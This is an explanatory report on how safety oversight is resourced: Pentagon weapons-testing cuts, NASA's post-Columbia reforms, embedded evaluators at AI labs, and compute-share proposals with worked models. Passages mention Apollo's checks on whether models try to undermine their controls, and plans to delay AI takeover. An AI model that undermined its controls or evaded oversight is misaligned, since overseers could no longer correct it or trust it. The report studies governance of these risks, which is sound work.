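The 2026 figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. The authorised total permits spending but does not provide the money. The Senate Armed Services Committee says its 2027 bill authorises the president's discretionary request, so the remaining $350 billion or so would presumably need other legislation. These totals include pay, ships and fuel, so AI spending may have grown faster or slower than the totals did.

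Hegseth's cut was meant to save about 34 cents for every $1,000 that Congress authorised for defence in 2026. Congress authorised $3.7 billion more than he had requested for research, development and testing, 12 times the intended yearly saving.

Autonomous weapons also gained powerful sponsors inside the Pentagon. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Hegseth created a manager for unmanned systems across the department in July 2026. On September 30, he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to get all the services to adopt drones and robots faster. Vincent (2026) obtained the plan, dated November 30, for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon is to choose a commander by January 7, 2027, and the command is to begin operating by October 1, 2027, the day after the legal protection for the seven test programmes expires.

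The command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't act. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems quickly. It doesn't mention testing, though a one-sentence mission can't cover everything. The plan gives the command "service-like authorities", and the existing services each have a test agency separate from their developers. If the new command buys its own drones, it will need its own test agency or have to borrow one, and DOT&E will have to find people to oversee the tests.

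### Was the office redundant?

MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office* reports that the department justified the cut by saying DOT&E duplicated work done elsewhere in the system for buying weapons. The services do run most operational tests themselves, but they also want the weapons and have often spent years defending them to Congress. In 1986, allegations that the Army had misled Congress about its Bradley armoured vehicle led lawmakers to put DOT&E in charge of live-fire testing too. A second review inevitably repeats some of the first, and it is useful only if the reviewer has no stake in the result.

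The argument that testing causes delay is stronger. Defence companies and their allies have long argued that independent testing adds large costs and delays, a claim that POGO's *Independent Weapons Testing Comes Under Fire Again* calls specious. Hegseth stated the trade-off openly in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Delivering a drone two years late can also lead to deaths, and soldiers who have nothing better may prefer one with known faults.

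The strength of this argument depends on the kind of fault. Suppose a cheap drone hits its target 80 percent of the time. Sending three gives a 99.2 percent chance that at least one hits, as long as they fail independently, so a commander can make up for poor reliability with numbers. But if each drone also has a 1 percent chance of attacking the wrong target, sending three raises the chance of at least one such mistake to almost 3 percent. Drones that run the same software may also not fail independently, because conditions that cause one to fail are likely to affect the others. Cheap drones might therefore need less engine testing than a fighter jet, but more testing of how they choose targets.

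Systems that learn, or that developers often retrain, also need more tests. To show with 95 percent confidence that a drone picks the wrong target less than 1 percent of the time, testers need 299 trials without a single mistake, because

$$0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495$$

Once the developer retrains the software, those 299 trials apply only to an earlier version of the drone. With monthly updates, testing each version from scratch would take 3,588 trials a year. Simulation could replace many of them, but somebody has to check that the simulation matches the battlefield. An office with three or four programmes per employee will struggle to do that, and few people know how to do it well. If those people have left for industry, rehiring them will take the Pentagon longer than restoring their posts.

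Testing was already slow and outdated in some ways before the cut. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations for modernising the department's test policies, such as consulting testers during a programme's planning and testing in repeated small rounds. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to Warren and Norcross, it had carried out none of the 13 by August 2026. Such reforms could make testing faster and better, but they require testers to join more programmes earlier, and the Pentagon had just dismissed many of its testers.

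The senior executives whom Hegseth removed ranked roughly equal to a two-star general, Defense News reports, so they could disagree with the officers in charge of a weapon nearly as equals. The office replaced them with action officers who took on the deputies' duties alongside their own and supervised nobody. The director told GAO that he was trying to turn these positions into senior supervisory jobs.

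### Failures in the field

According to Defense News, GAO found a higher risk that weapons will reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but it did not confirm a case or link the cut to any weapon that failed in service. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicts that the money wasted on faulty weapons will far exceed the savings.

The lack of a known failure is not yet reassuring, because a programme that left the oversight list in 2025 may not deliver a weapon for years, and some faults appear only in combat. The cut also makes failures harder to trace. If a drone attacks the wrong vehicle in 2028, investigators will want to know whether an operational test should have caught the fault. They could look up what DOT&E's assessors had written if the office was watching the programme, but for one of the roughly 95 middle-tier programmes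 that it wasn't watching in February 2026, they would have to rely on the service that bought the drone.

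## Do ring-fenced budgets protect safety work?

A ring-fenced budget can stop managers from taking a safety team's money, but only if someone else controls it and decides what counts as safety work. The best-documented test comes from NASA, which gave its technical and safety reviewers separate funding after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. No frontier lab appears to have published an internal safety budget of this kind, so the evidence on AI comes mostly from pledges, new rules and outside evaluators.

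### Five forms of protection

Organisations can protect the resources for safety work in five main ways, which differ mostly in who is able to weaken them.

| Protection | How it works | Who can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Leaders announce an amount or a goal | The same leaders, at some cost to their reputation |
| Internal budget line | A named owner, such as a head of safety, controls the money | The chief executive or the board |
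| Separate appropriation | A legislature votes money for the function by name | The legislature, or officials who leave posts unfilled |
| Legal duty | A law or code obliges the organisation to give the function enough | A regulator or court that accepts a low figure as enough |
| Outside body | People with a different employer do the work | The organisation, by limiting what they can see |

A pledge can still be useful inside a company. Anthropic hopes its public safety goals will act as a "forcing function", because many of them need departments with different managers to work together. But the company can also drop a goal on its own. In May 2026, it decided not to set a new goal for data retention because it thought other internal processes would keep the work moving. OpenAI's 20 percent pledge was even looser, so the Superalignment team had to ask for chips every quarter.

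An internal budget line changes who has to ask for resources. If a head of safety owns 500 chips, a research manager who wants 100 of them must persuade her to give them up. If the chips are in a shared pool, she must persuade the manager or their boss to let her use them. The chief executive can overrule her in either case, but has to do it openly if she owns the chips.

A separate appropriation protects an office's funding better than its staffing. For example, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office lost most of its posts while keeping its own line in the president's budget.

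### What investigators found at NASA

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on February 1, 2003, as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. Insulating foam had hit its left wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced NASA's weak safety organisation back four decades. In the early 1960s, NASA briefly had an office for reliability and quality, but the human space flight programme paid for it, and by 1963 it had disappeared from the organisation charts. Contractors and project offices then assessed the risks of their own programmes.

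Reforms after two disasters did not change this arrangement enough. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, Congress created a safety panel that could advise NASA but not give it orders. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA set up a safety office at headquarters, but the board found that safety staff elsewhere in the agency still depended on programmes and field centres for funding. The board concluded that NASA had no independent safety programme (PBS, 2003).

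Dependence on a programme affects safety decisions as well as salaries. In October 2002, foam hit one of the shuttle's boosters. Shuttle managers, who were also responsible for the launch schedule, chose not to class the strike as an in-flight anomaly, a label that would have put more pressure on them to fix the problem before flying again. Warwick quotes a board member, Stephen Turcotte: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

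The board therefore recommended, in text published by Spaceflight Now, that NASA headquarters directly fund an independent technical authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost. Only this authority would be able to grant waivers from technical standards, and it would decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. The board also wanted headquarters' safety office to have independent funding and direct authority over safety throughout the shuttle programme.

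### What changed afterwards

NASA's administrator promised to comply with all the recommendations. In 2003, the agency opened the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which can run its own tests on other programmes' problems. NASA began giving named engineers independent technical authority in 2005, and reorganised the system a year later.

| | Before the accident | What the board recommended | The system after 2006 |
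|---|---|---|---|
| Funding of technical and safety reviewers | Largely from the programmes and centres | Directly from headquarters | Independent of the programme under review |
| Waivers from technical requirements | The programme decides | The technical authority alone decides | The technical authority has to approve |
| Disagreements | Mostly settled within the programme | The authority verifies launch readiness itself | A formal appeal can go up to the administrator |

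Under the later system, an engineer can work beside a programme's staff every day without relying on the programme manager for a salary. This is a compromise between the board's separate authority and the need to know what the programme is doing.

The launch of Discovery in July 2006 tested the reforms. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against flying because of the remaining danger from foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and they didn't try to stop the launch, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The shuttle returned safely. Independent reviewers could now object openly, but the administrator still made the final decision, and he also had to worry about the schedule.

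The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without losing another crew, which is weaker evidence for the reforms than it sounds. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights. If the risk had stayed at that rate, the chance of 22 flights without a loss would still have been

$$\left(\frac{111}{113}\right)^{22} \approx 0.68$$

NASA also changed the fuel tank and started inspecting the shuttle's heat shield in orbit, so even a real improvement would not be due only to the new funding and authority.

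Later reviews found that NASA had built the system but had trouble maintaining it. In 2005, an outside task group judged that the agency had met 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the next flight, including one to prepare a detailed plan for the new authority. But GAO reported in 2017 that some officials in NASA's new deep-space programme had independent authority over engineering or safety while also holding programme jobs that exposed them to cost and schedule pressure. Fourteen years after the accident, part of the separation had eroded without NASA ever abolishing it, much as Rasmussen's account of drift would predict.

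*Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* says the board also criticised the White House, Congress and NASA headquarters for "creating resource and schedule strains". No internal ring-fence could have restrained them. According to Warwick, NASA had cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40 percent in the 1990s. A safety office guaranteed 5 percent of that budget would have lost 40 percent of its money too. A fixed sum would have protected it better during the cuts, but at a fast-growing AI lab it would become a shrinking share of the budget.

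### Legal duties to resource AI safety

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, contains the closest thing to a duty for frontier labs to resource safety work. Developers sign the code voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons. Signatories promise to give the people who manage these risks appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and compute. The company's management bodies must oversee the allocation.

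The code's list is useful because it includes compute. But it sets no minimum, and people can easily disagree about what is "appropriate". US law similarly entitles the Pentagon's director of testing to "sufficient professional staff", but that did not prevent the cut to 30 civilians.

A regulator could check whether a safety team's resources were appropriate by asking for records that labs don't normally publish, such as a list of the team's requests for compute, with the date and reason for each refusal. That would be more informative than a statement that the resources were appropriate. It would also have settled much of the dispute about OpenAI's Superalignment team.

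California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no equivalent duty. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The framework must describe the internal governance that will ensure the company carries it out, but the law doesn't specify how many people or chips this requires. It also requires developers to report serious safety incidents and protects staff who raise concerns.

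A lab could create a duty for itself under this law by writing a resource minimum into its framework. Breaking that commitment could then bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic appears to have been using $1 million of safety compute about every six hours, so the penalty alone wouldn't deter a large lab. The lab could also amend its framework to remove the minimum, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons, so staff and outsiders could at least see that the protection had gone.

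### Outside evaluators

A lab can't cut an evaluator's salary if someone else pays it, but the lab can still restrict what the evaluator sees. The arrangements labs announced in autumn 2026 therefore depend on access as much as on money.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started to get employee-like access. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

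METR also has its own funding, and reported in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. Losing access to Anthropic would damage its work but would not necessarily bankrupt it.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture ties evaluation funding more closely to the company being evaluated. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic's minimum would average $200 million a year, 20 times the budget of the US government's testing centre. Stanciuc notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also helps businesses and governments use AI, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with a leading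 developer.

OpenAI's pilot for outside evaluators is narrower. On September 12, Sam Altman pledged to give them employee-level access. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as partners. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised.

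The terms vary between partners. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to check whether models try to undermine the controls on them. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. So if an employee said that managers had ignored a warning, the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

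Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether they get any further access they ask for. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce can also take disputes directly to that committee, which few employees can do.

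Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may well make models safer, but it gives the public less of a check on OpenAI.

| Arrangement | Who pays | What the company can withhold | What can end or limit access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR has its own funding, and Anthropic supplies equipment and offices | Information in narrow categories agreed beforehand | Anthropic, which grants access voluntarily |
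| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic and Accenture | No industry standard exists yet | Anthropic, which is also a source of the money |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI supplies tools and compute | Confidential evidence and unconfirmed employee accounts | The pilot lasts four months |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce accepts no payment, and OpenAI covers compute | Non-public information and results on internal models | The pilot lasts six weeks, and OpenAI decides on extra access |

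Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The essay came out a month before Anthropic described the terms, but the objection about authority still applies. METR's October assessment partly answers the worry about ties, because METR publicly reported how much evidence Anthropic had removed. METR could embarrass Anthropic but couldn't make the company release the evidence.

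A shared body might weaken each lab's control over its evaluators. In July, Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis had proposed one based on FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain that the industry funds FINRA and that a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

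The current plan does not include a government supervisor. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order didn't get enough support inside the administration. The proposed authority would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and would certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers have not been settled. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gives a target launch date of the end of 2026 or early 2027.

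Unless a law required labs to join, such a body would lack FINRA's main power over its members. Most US brokerages that deal with the public must belong to FINRA, so they can't quit over an inspection they dislike. An AI lab could stop paying its dues and keep selling models. 李 adds in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the founders haven't decided whether the body will run tests itself or who must join. Meta and many developers of open models aren't expected to be in the first round of assessments.

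Pooled money would still help if an independent board chose which evaluator went to which lab. A lab that disliked a report could then complain, but it couldn't replace the evaluator with a gentler one. But all the labs might prefer cheap, lenient standards, which is a reason to include public money or a government supervisor. By December 15, Anthropic plans to publish a proposal on how governments can support embedded evaluators, including their funding.

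### How a ring-fence fails

Relabelling existing work is the easiest way to get around a protected budget. Suppose a lab spends 8 percent of its budget on work it calls safety and another 7 percent on misuse classifiers and reliability. If it then adopts a 15 percent minimum for safety, the finance department can meet it by moving the second group of projects under the safety heading, without hiring anyone or reallocating any compute.

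The floor can also hide a later cut to the original safety work. If spending on classifiers and reliability rises with sales from 7 percent to 10 percent, the lab can reduce that work to 5 percent and still report 15 percent in total.

| Share of the lab's budget | Before the floor | After relabelling | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work originally called safety | 8% | 8% | 5% |
| Classifiers and reliability | 7% | 7% | 10% |
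| Reported safety share | 8% | 15% | 15% |

If the rule had covered only the original kind of safety work, the lab would have had to raise that work's share from 8 percent to 15 percent. Defining safety work therefore gives someone more influence than choosing the required percentage. The lab should settle the definition before it sets the minimum, and an auditor should check any changes to the definition.

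A floor set as a percentage also needs a defined total. If a lab owns 1,000 chips and rents another 1,000, then 15 percent of the chips it owns is 7.5 percent of the chips it uses. Managers could shrink the protected share further by renting more of their capacity, even without intending to weaken safety.

A lab can keep a ring-fenced safety budget intact and still cut the safety work outside it. For example, a lab might reserve 100 chips for alignment research and have another 60, unprotected, for evaluation. If it cuts evaluation to 30 under pressure, the reserved budget is unchanged, but safety work as a whole has lost 19 percent of its chips. US school grants have rules to prevent a similar problem. Districts must use federal money to "supplement, not supplant" their own. A lab could likewise promise that new protected money will add to its existing safety spending.

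A team with plenty of money may still lack authority. At NASA, the investigators wanted reviewers to decide what counted as an anomaly, because a programme could otherwise avoid review by classifying a problem as something less serious. Similarly, if an AI lab's product team can record an agent's unexpected behaviour as a software bug, even a safety team with plenty of compute may never get to investigate it.

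Independence can also isolate a safety team from the people who build the system, as Google's responsibility staff feared when their team joined global affairs. NASA's later system partly addresses this by placing reviewers inside a programme but funding them from elsewhere. But the reviewers may come to share their colleagues' enthusiasm for launching, and GAO's findings suggest that the separation between reviewing and programme work needs regular checking.

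### The case for flexible budgets

Managers need to be able to move resources quickly when a new danger appears. Anthropic could reassign about 150 product engineers in April 2026 because no rule tied them to product work. A month later, it postponed two ambitious security projects to speed up ordinary improvements. A strict budget for the ambitious projects would have prevented that choice, even if the ordinary work would have done more for safety.

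A protected budget can also waste resources. If a team loses any chips it hasn't used by the end of the quarter, it may run experiments of little value. A lab with few good safety projects could do better by spending a year training researchers and buying the compute later, but it would need a way to hold its managers to the later purchase.

Much of this case applies more to narrow fences than to an overall minimum for safety work. Such a minimum doesn't prevent a lab from adding 150 engineers, because it limits only how far resources can fall. It also lets managers move money from alignment to security in an emergency. But a broad category makes it easier to relabel other work as safety work, and alignment research could lose money to security year after year while the total stayed above the minimum.

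A lab could protect a small amount for each safety function and leave the rest of the safety budget flexible. In an emergency, the head of safety could lend part of a protected amount to another team, with a written reason and a return date. The board would see every overdue loan. The lab could still respond within a day, and a team whose chips were never returned would have specific grounds for complaint.

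## How much compute should go to safety, and who should give it up?

Recent proposals would raise safety research's share of a lab's compute from about 4 percent, the level that Anthropic's July estimate implies, to between 11 and 25 percent. None of these targets is based on measurements of what extra safety compute achieves. Labs would have to take the extra compute from customers or from capability research, and only a cut to capability research would also give safety teams more time.

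### The targets

Gan notes that in 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. They asked for a share of money, not compute, and ethical use covers more than the safety research in the newer proposals.

In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests that the US government set rules for how labs divide their compute. Labs would have to spend at least 70 percent on outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. The customer minimum keeps revenue coming in, and the safety minimum reflects the large amounts of compute that some research and monitoring need. The group is confident that limits this strict make sense once AI can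 fully automate software engineering, and would try a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent before then.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a November plan from the same group, starts by limiting capability work instead. In its example, a company cuts capability work from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent. Of the 46 points this frees, 32 go to customers, 7 to classifiers that check for misuse, and 7 to research that adds little to capabilities. The safety benefit would therefore come mostly from the slowdown. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think this delay is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

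The smallest demand, also from November, is in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. It calls for a quarter of compute to go to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one number. The share would rise further as models improved.

These figures are shares of different totals, so the table converts them to a common one. Where a proposal doesn't specify how much of all compute goes to research, the table uses 60 to 70 percent, an assumption based on Anthropic's accounts.

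| Source of the figure | Safety's share of research compute | Safety's share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate for a week in July 2026 | 6% | 3.6–4.2% |
| Bengio and co-authors, if the budget were all compute | 33% | 20–23% |
| AI Futures Project | 83% | 25% |
| Dean and Larsen, counting all research that adds little to capabilities | 37% | 11% |
| ptd, if the 25% is of all compute | 36–42% | 25% |

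Two plans that give safety the same 25 percent of compute can differ greatly in how fast capabilities advance. The AI Futures Project's plan would give safety research five times as much compute as capability research, while ptd's could leave capability research with nearly twice as much as safety.

### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

ptd takes the 25 percent from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost. The score of 205 comes from comparing damage. ptd puts the worst nuclear disaster, Chernobyl, at $700 billion and the most damaging AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time scored 169. If danger doubles with every 5 points, and *D* is the cost of the Binance hack in billions of dollars, AI reaches the scale of Chernobyl at a score of

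$$169 + 5\log_2\frac{700}{D}$$

This gives 203 if the hack cost $6 billion and 208 if it cost $3 billion. ptd admits that the doubling rule is heavily simplified and inaccurate. If danger doubled every 10 points instead, the same calculation would give 238 to 248, so the trigger depends strongly on how many points it takes for danger to double, which nobody has measured.

The comparison is an even weaker guide to what share of compute should go to safety. A nuclear plant has to meet safety standards, and the builder pays whatever that costs, so safety's share of the budget depends on those standards and the price of everything else. Suppose a plant costs $10 billion, including $2.5 billion for safety. If the other parts become half as expensive, safety's share rises from 25 to 40 percent, although the plant is no safer. The safety money also goes mostly to equipment that engineers already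 know how to build, while much of a lab's safety compute would go to research that might fail. The share of early reactor research that went to safety would be a closer comparison.

ptd's case doesn't depend entirely on the analogy. The post describes 25 percent as a "bad joke" next to the stricter plans, given how close a score of 205 is to AI that outperforms top experts. Its aim is a specific commitment that companies might accept and governments could build on. That is a reasonable political argument for picking some number, but no evidence that 25 is the right one.

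### Gan's model, step by step

Gan asks how a regulator could reduce the chance of catastrophe while limiting what customers lose. His scenario begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when it outperforms top experts, 18 months later if nobody slows down. The fractions of compute for capability research (*x*), safety research (*s*) and customers (*i*) again add up to one, and at full speed they are 50, 5 and 45 percent. The pace of capability research is

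$$\text{pace} = \phi\sqrt{xK}$$

where *K* is the lab's total compute, which doubles every six months, and φ is the research productivity of its current models, which rises tenfold over the period. The square root means that a lab needs four times the research compute to double its pace.

Suppose the lab cuts capability research from 50 to 40 percent. At any given date and level of capability, its pace becomes

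$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40}{0.50}} \approx 0.894$$

of what it was, a slowdown of about 11 percent. The lab reaches the end of the period after 19.3 months instead of 18. This delay is only 7 percent, because the lab's compute keeps growing and the later stages arrive when it has more chips.

If the 10 points go to safety, safety's share triples from 5 to 15 percent. Gan assumes that half of what a lab ordinarily learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, because staff learn from studying models already in use, for example. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share:

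$$\text{learning rate} = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}\right)$$

Here σ is the rate of learning at the original 5 percent. Tripling the safety share speeds up learning by 37 percent.

Safety knowledge, *S*, then reduces the monthly danger of losing control of AI:

$$\text{danger} = (h + k \times \text{pace})\,e^{-S}$$

*h* is the risk from using a model of a given capability for a month, and *k* is the risk from each step to a stronger model. Slowing down gives safety researchers more time to learn before each step, but the lab also runs each dangerous model for longer. *H* is the sum of these risks over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$.

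### Customers or capability research?

Taking 10 points from customers instead would leave every capability date unchanged. Customers would still have 35 percent of compute. By Gan's measure, in which each extra chip is worth less than the last, they would lose about 12 percent of the value they get during the 18 months. Taking the points from capability research would leave customers with their chips but make them wait longer for better models.

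Taking compute from capability research also makes customers wait longer for the chips it releases when it finishes. In Gan's scenario, the lab no longer needs capability research after the 18 months, so customers could in principle get 95 percent of compute. If they can use all of it, they lose a lot with every month of delay, and they lose less if safety compute comes from their share at the start. If the chips are unsuited to serving customers, a delay matters little to them, and capability research should give up compute too.

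If customers could use more than 63.5 percent of the lab's compute after the period ends, taking compute from them gains more safety for each unit of service they lose than taking it from capability research. Below that share, taking it from capability research gains more. Gan calculates this threshold for one division of compute, with 50 percent for capability research, 14.8 percent for safety and 35.2 percent for customers.

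The threshold rises with the size of the sacrifice. In Gan's main case, customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have had during the 18 months. At three times that loss, the threshold exceeds 100 percent, so capability research is the better source of compute however many chips customers could use later, because customers would have so little compute left that taking more would hurt them too much.

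A lab that already uses much of its compute for capability research can also cut that research with less delay. Gan calculates that once capability research takes more than about 64 percent of compute, cutting it causes less delay than taking compute from customers, even if customers could use every freed chip. He argues that Anthropic is past this point because at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on something other than paying customers. But not all of that is capability research. If research and development takes 60 to 70 percent of Anthropic's compute, and 6 percent of that is safety, capability research takes about 56 to 66 percent, so Anthropic could be above or below the threshold.

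### What the fall from 75 to 51 percent means

Gan finds that the modelled probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent when customers bear a loss of 11.5 percent. All the extra safety compute comes from customers, and the lab uses more of it early, because knowledge gained early reduces more of the later danger. Letting the regulator cut capability research too would improve the result by less than one percentage point at this level of loss.

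These percentages come from an assumed scenario and are not a forecast. The 75 percent comes from AI Futures Project, which offered it "for the sake of example". Gan also had to assume how well safety research works, so he set σ such that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability from 75 to 40 percent, again following the group's example. At that setting, even the original 5 percent share reduces the monthly danger by almost 80 percent by the end of the 18 months. If safety research is less productive than this, funding it would help less.

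Where the compute should come from also depends on this assumption. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, taking a unit of compute from capability research would reduce danger less than taking it from customers. The danger from the extra months with dangerous models in use would outweigh the benefit of what researchers learned in that time.

If the probability of catastrophe starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. That is a smaller drop in percentage points but a larger one in proportion (44 percent instead of 32). The model is more useful for showing which facts matter, such as whether freed chips can serve customers, than for predicting how many percentage points of risk a budget would remove. It also includes only one lab and represents rivals with a rule that no capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

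### How a lab could disclose its compute use

Any of these limits requires outsiders to know how a lab uses its chips. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 lab employees, says the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow development across the frontier. Companies can already sort some of their compute by use. In one July week, Anthropic estimated that safety took 6 percent of its research and development compute and research driven by AI took 12 percent, according to EconoTimes.

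Dean and Larsen propose a regular disclosure, perhaps every two weeks, which a company would prepare in three stages:

1. It logs every job on its chips, with the owner, the type of chip, the hours used, and details such as the code and data.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents, and uses AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. It also estimates how much compute sat idle.
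3. It publishes the totals, its methods, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of about 30 projects that it classed as adding little to capabilities.

An independent auditor then checks the result. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety framework that California requires, and later in financial reports or another channel that carries real liability. They expect the threat of liability to make chief executives check their figures carefully.

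The sample of 30 projects could catch large mistakes. Projects that use more compute are more likely to be chosen, so if 10 percent of the compute in this category belongs to capability research, the sample has about a 96 percent chance ($1 - 0.9^{30}$) of including at least one misclassified project. If only 2 percent is misclassified, the chance falls to 45 percent. The chance of catching a mistake is lower than these figures, because someone also has to recognise it from a short description.

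### Why safety is harder to verify than customer use

Auditors can identify customer service workloads more easily than safety research, because they can look for a paying account and a request. Cloud providers can also tell whether a job is training a model or running one, according to research that Gan cites. But a safety experiment and a capability experiment may use the same code, chips and model. A researcher who studies why a model gives up on long tasks might learn how to make it more honest about failure, more likely to succeed, or both.

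Dean and Larsen class any research that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety. This makes it harder for labs to evade a cap by relabelling work, but a lab near its limit might drop useful safety projects because they would count towards the cap. A cap also doesn't guarantee any safety research, since a lab could comply by using all the freed chips to serve customers.

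AI Futures Project would avoid having to distinguish safety research from capability research by making labs publish the code and results from their protected safety compute. A lab that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors. But a lab may not want to use its most valuable code in research it has to publish, which could make the experiments less relevant to its real models. The group would therefore allow some redactions and start with a minimum of 5 percent of the lab's compute, low enough that little would go wrong if the lab spent it all on capabilities. The minimum would rise to 25 percent only after the rules seemed to be working.

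Dean and Larsen think their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies had strong reasons to mislead auditors. They say they are not very confident in any given detail of the plan, and no lab appears to have tested it.

If the 6 percent error means six percentage points of all compute, a lab that reported 15 percent for capability research might be using 21 percent. By Gan's square-root rule, it would then advance about 18 percent faster than it would at 15 percent. An auditor could still confirm a cut from 66 to 20 percent. But six points is more than Anthropic's entire safety share, so the auditor could not tell whether a lab had doubled its safety research from 4 to 8 percent of compute. Such audits are better suited to large limits on capability research than to small safety minimums.

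### Compute limits or training pauses

Many people in the industry now want to "pace" AI, but Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what that means in practice. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that capabilities had to advance more slowly so that prevention could keep up.

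In November, he described two ways to do this: limit the compute that labs use for research and development, or block the training and release of stronger models until safeguards improve. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to both but more "enthusiastic" about pauses, because they give companies a reason to build safer technology. A lab with better safeguards could resume training sooner after a pause, but a compute cap would limit it as much as any other lab.

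Pauses depend on someone being able to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements while companies pressed them to approve, and might approve dangerous models. Westover also thinks such pauses would come too late, comparing them to planning to brake only when close to a cliff.

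The AI Futures Project, which published Westover's post, said in August that its best guess at the ideal system was limits based on independent risk assessments, though this system would take longer to prepare and could be hard to run well. It also admitted that most of the extra time gained from a fixed compute share comes while models are still relatively weak. Extra months are more valuable later, when the danger is greater and AI can do more of the safety research.

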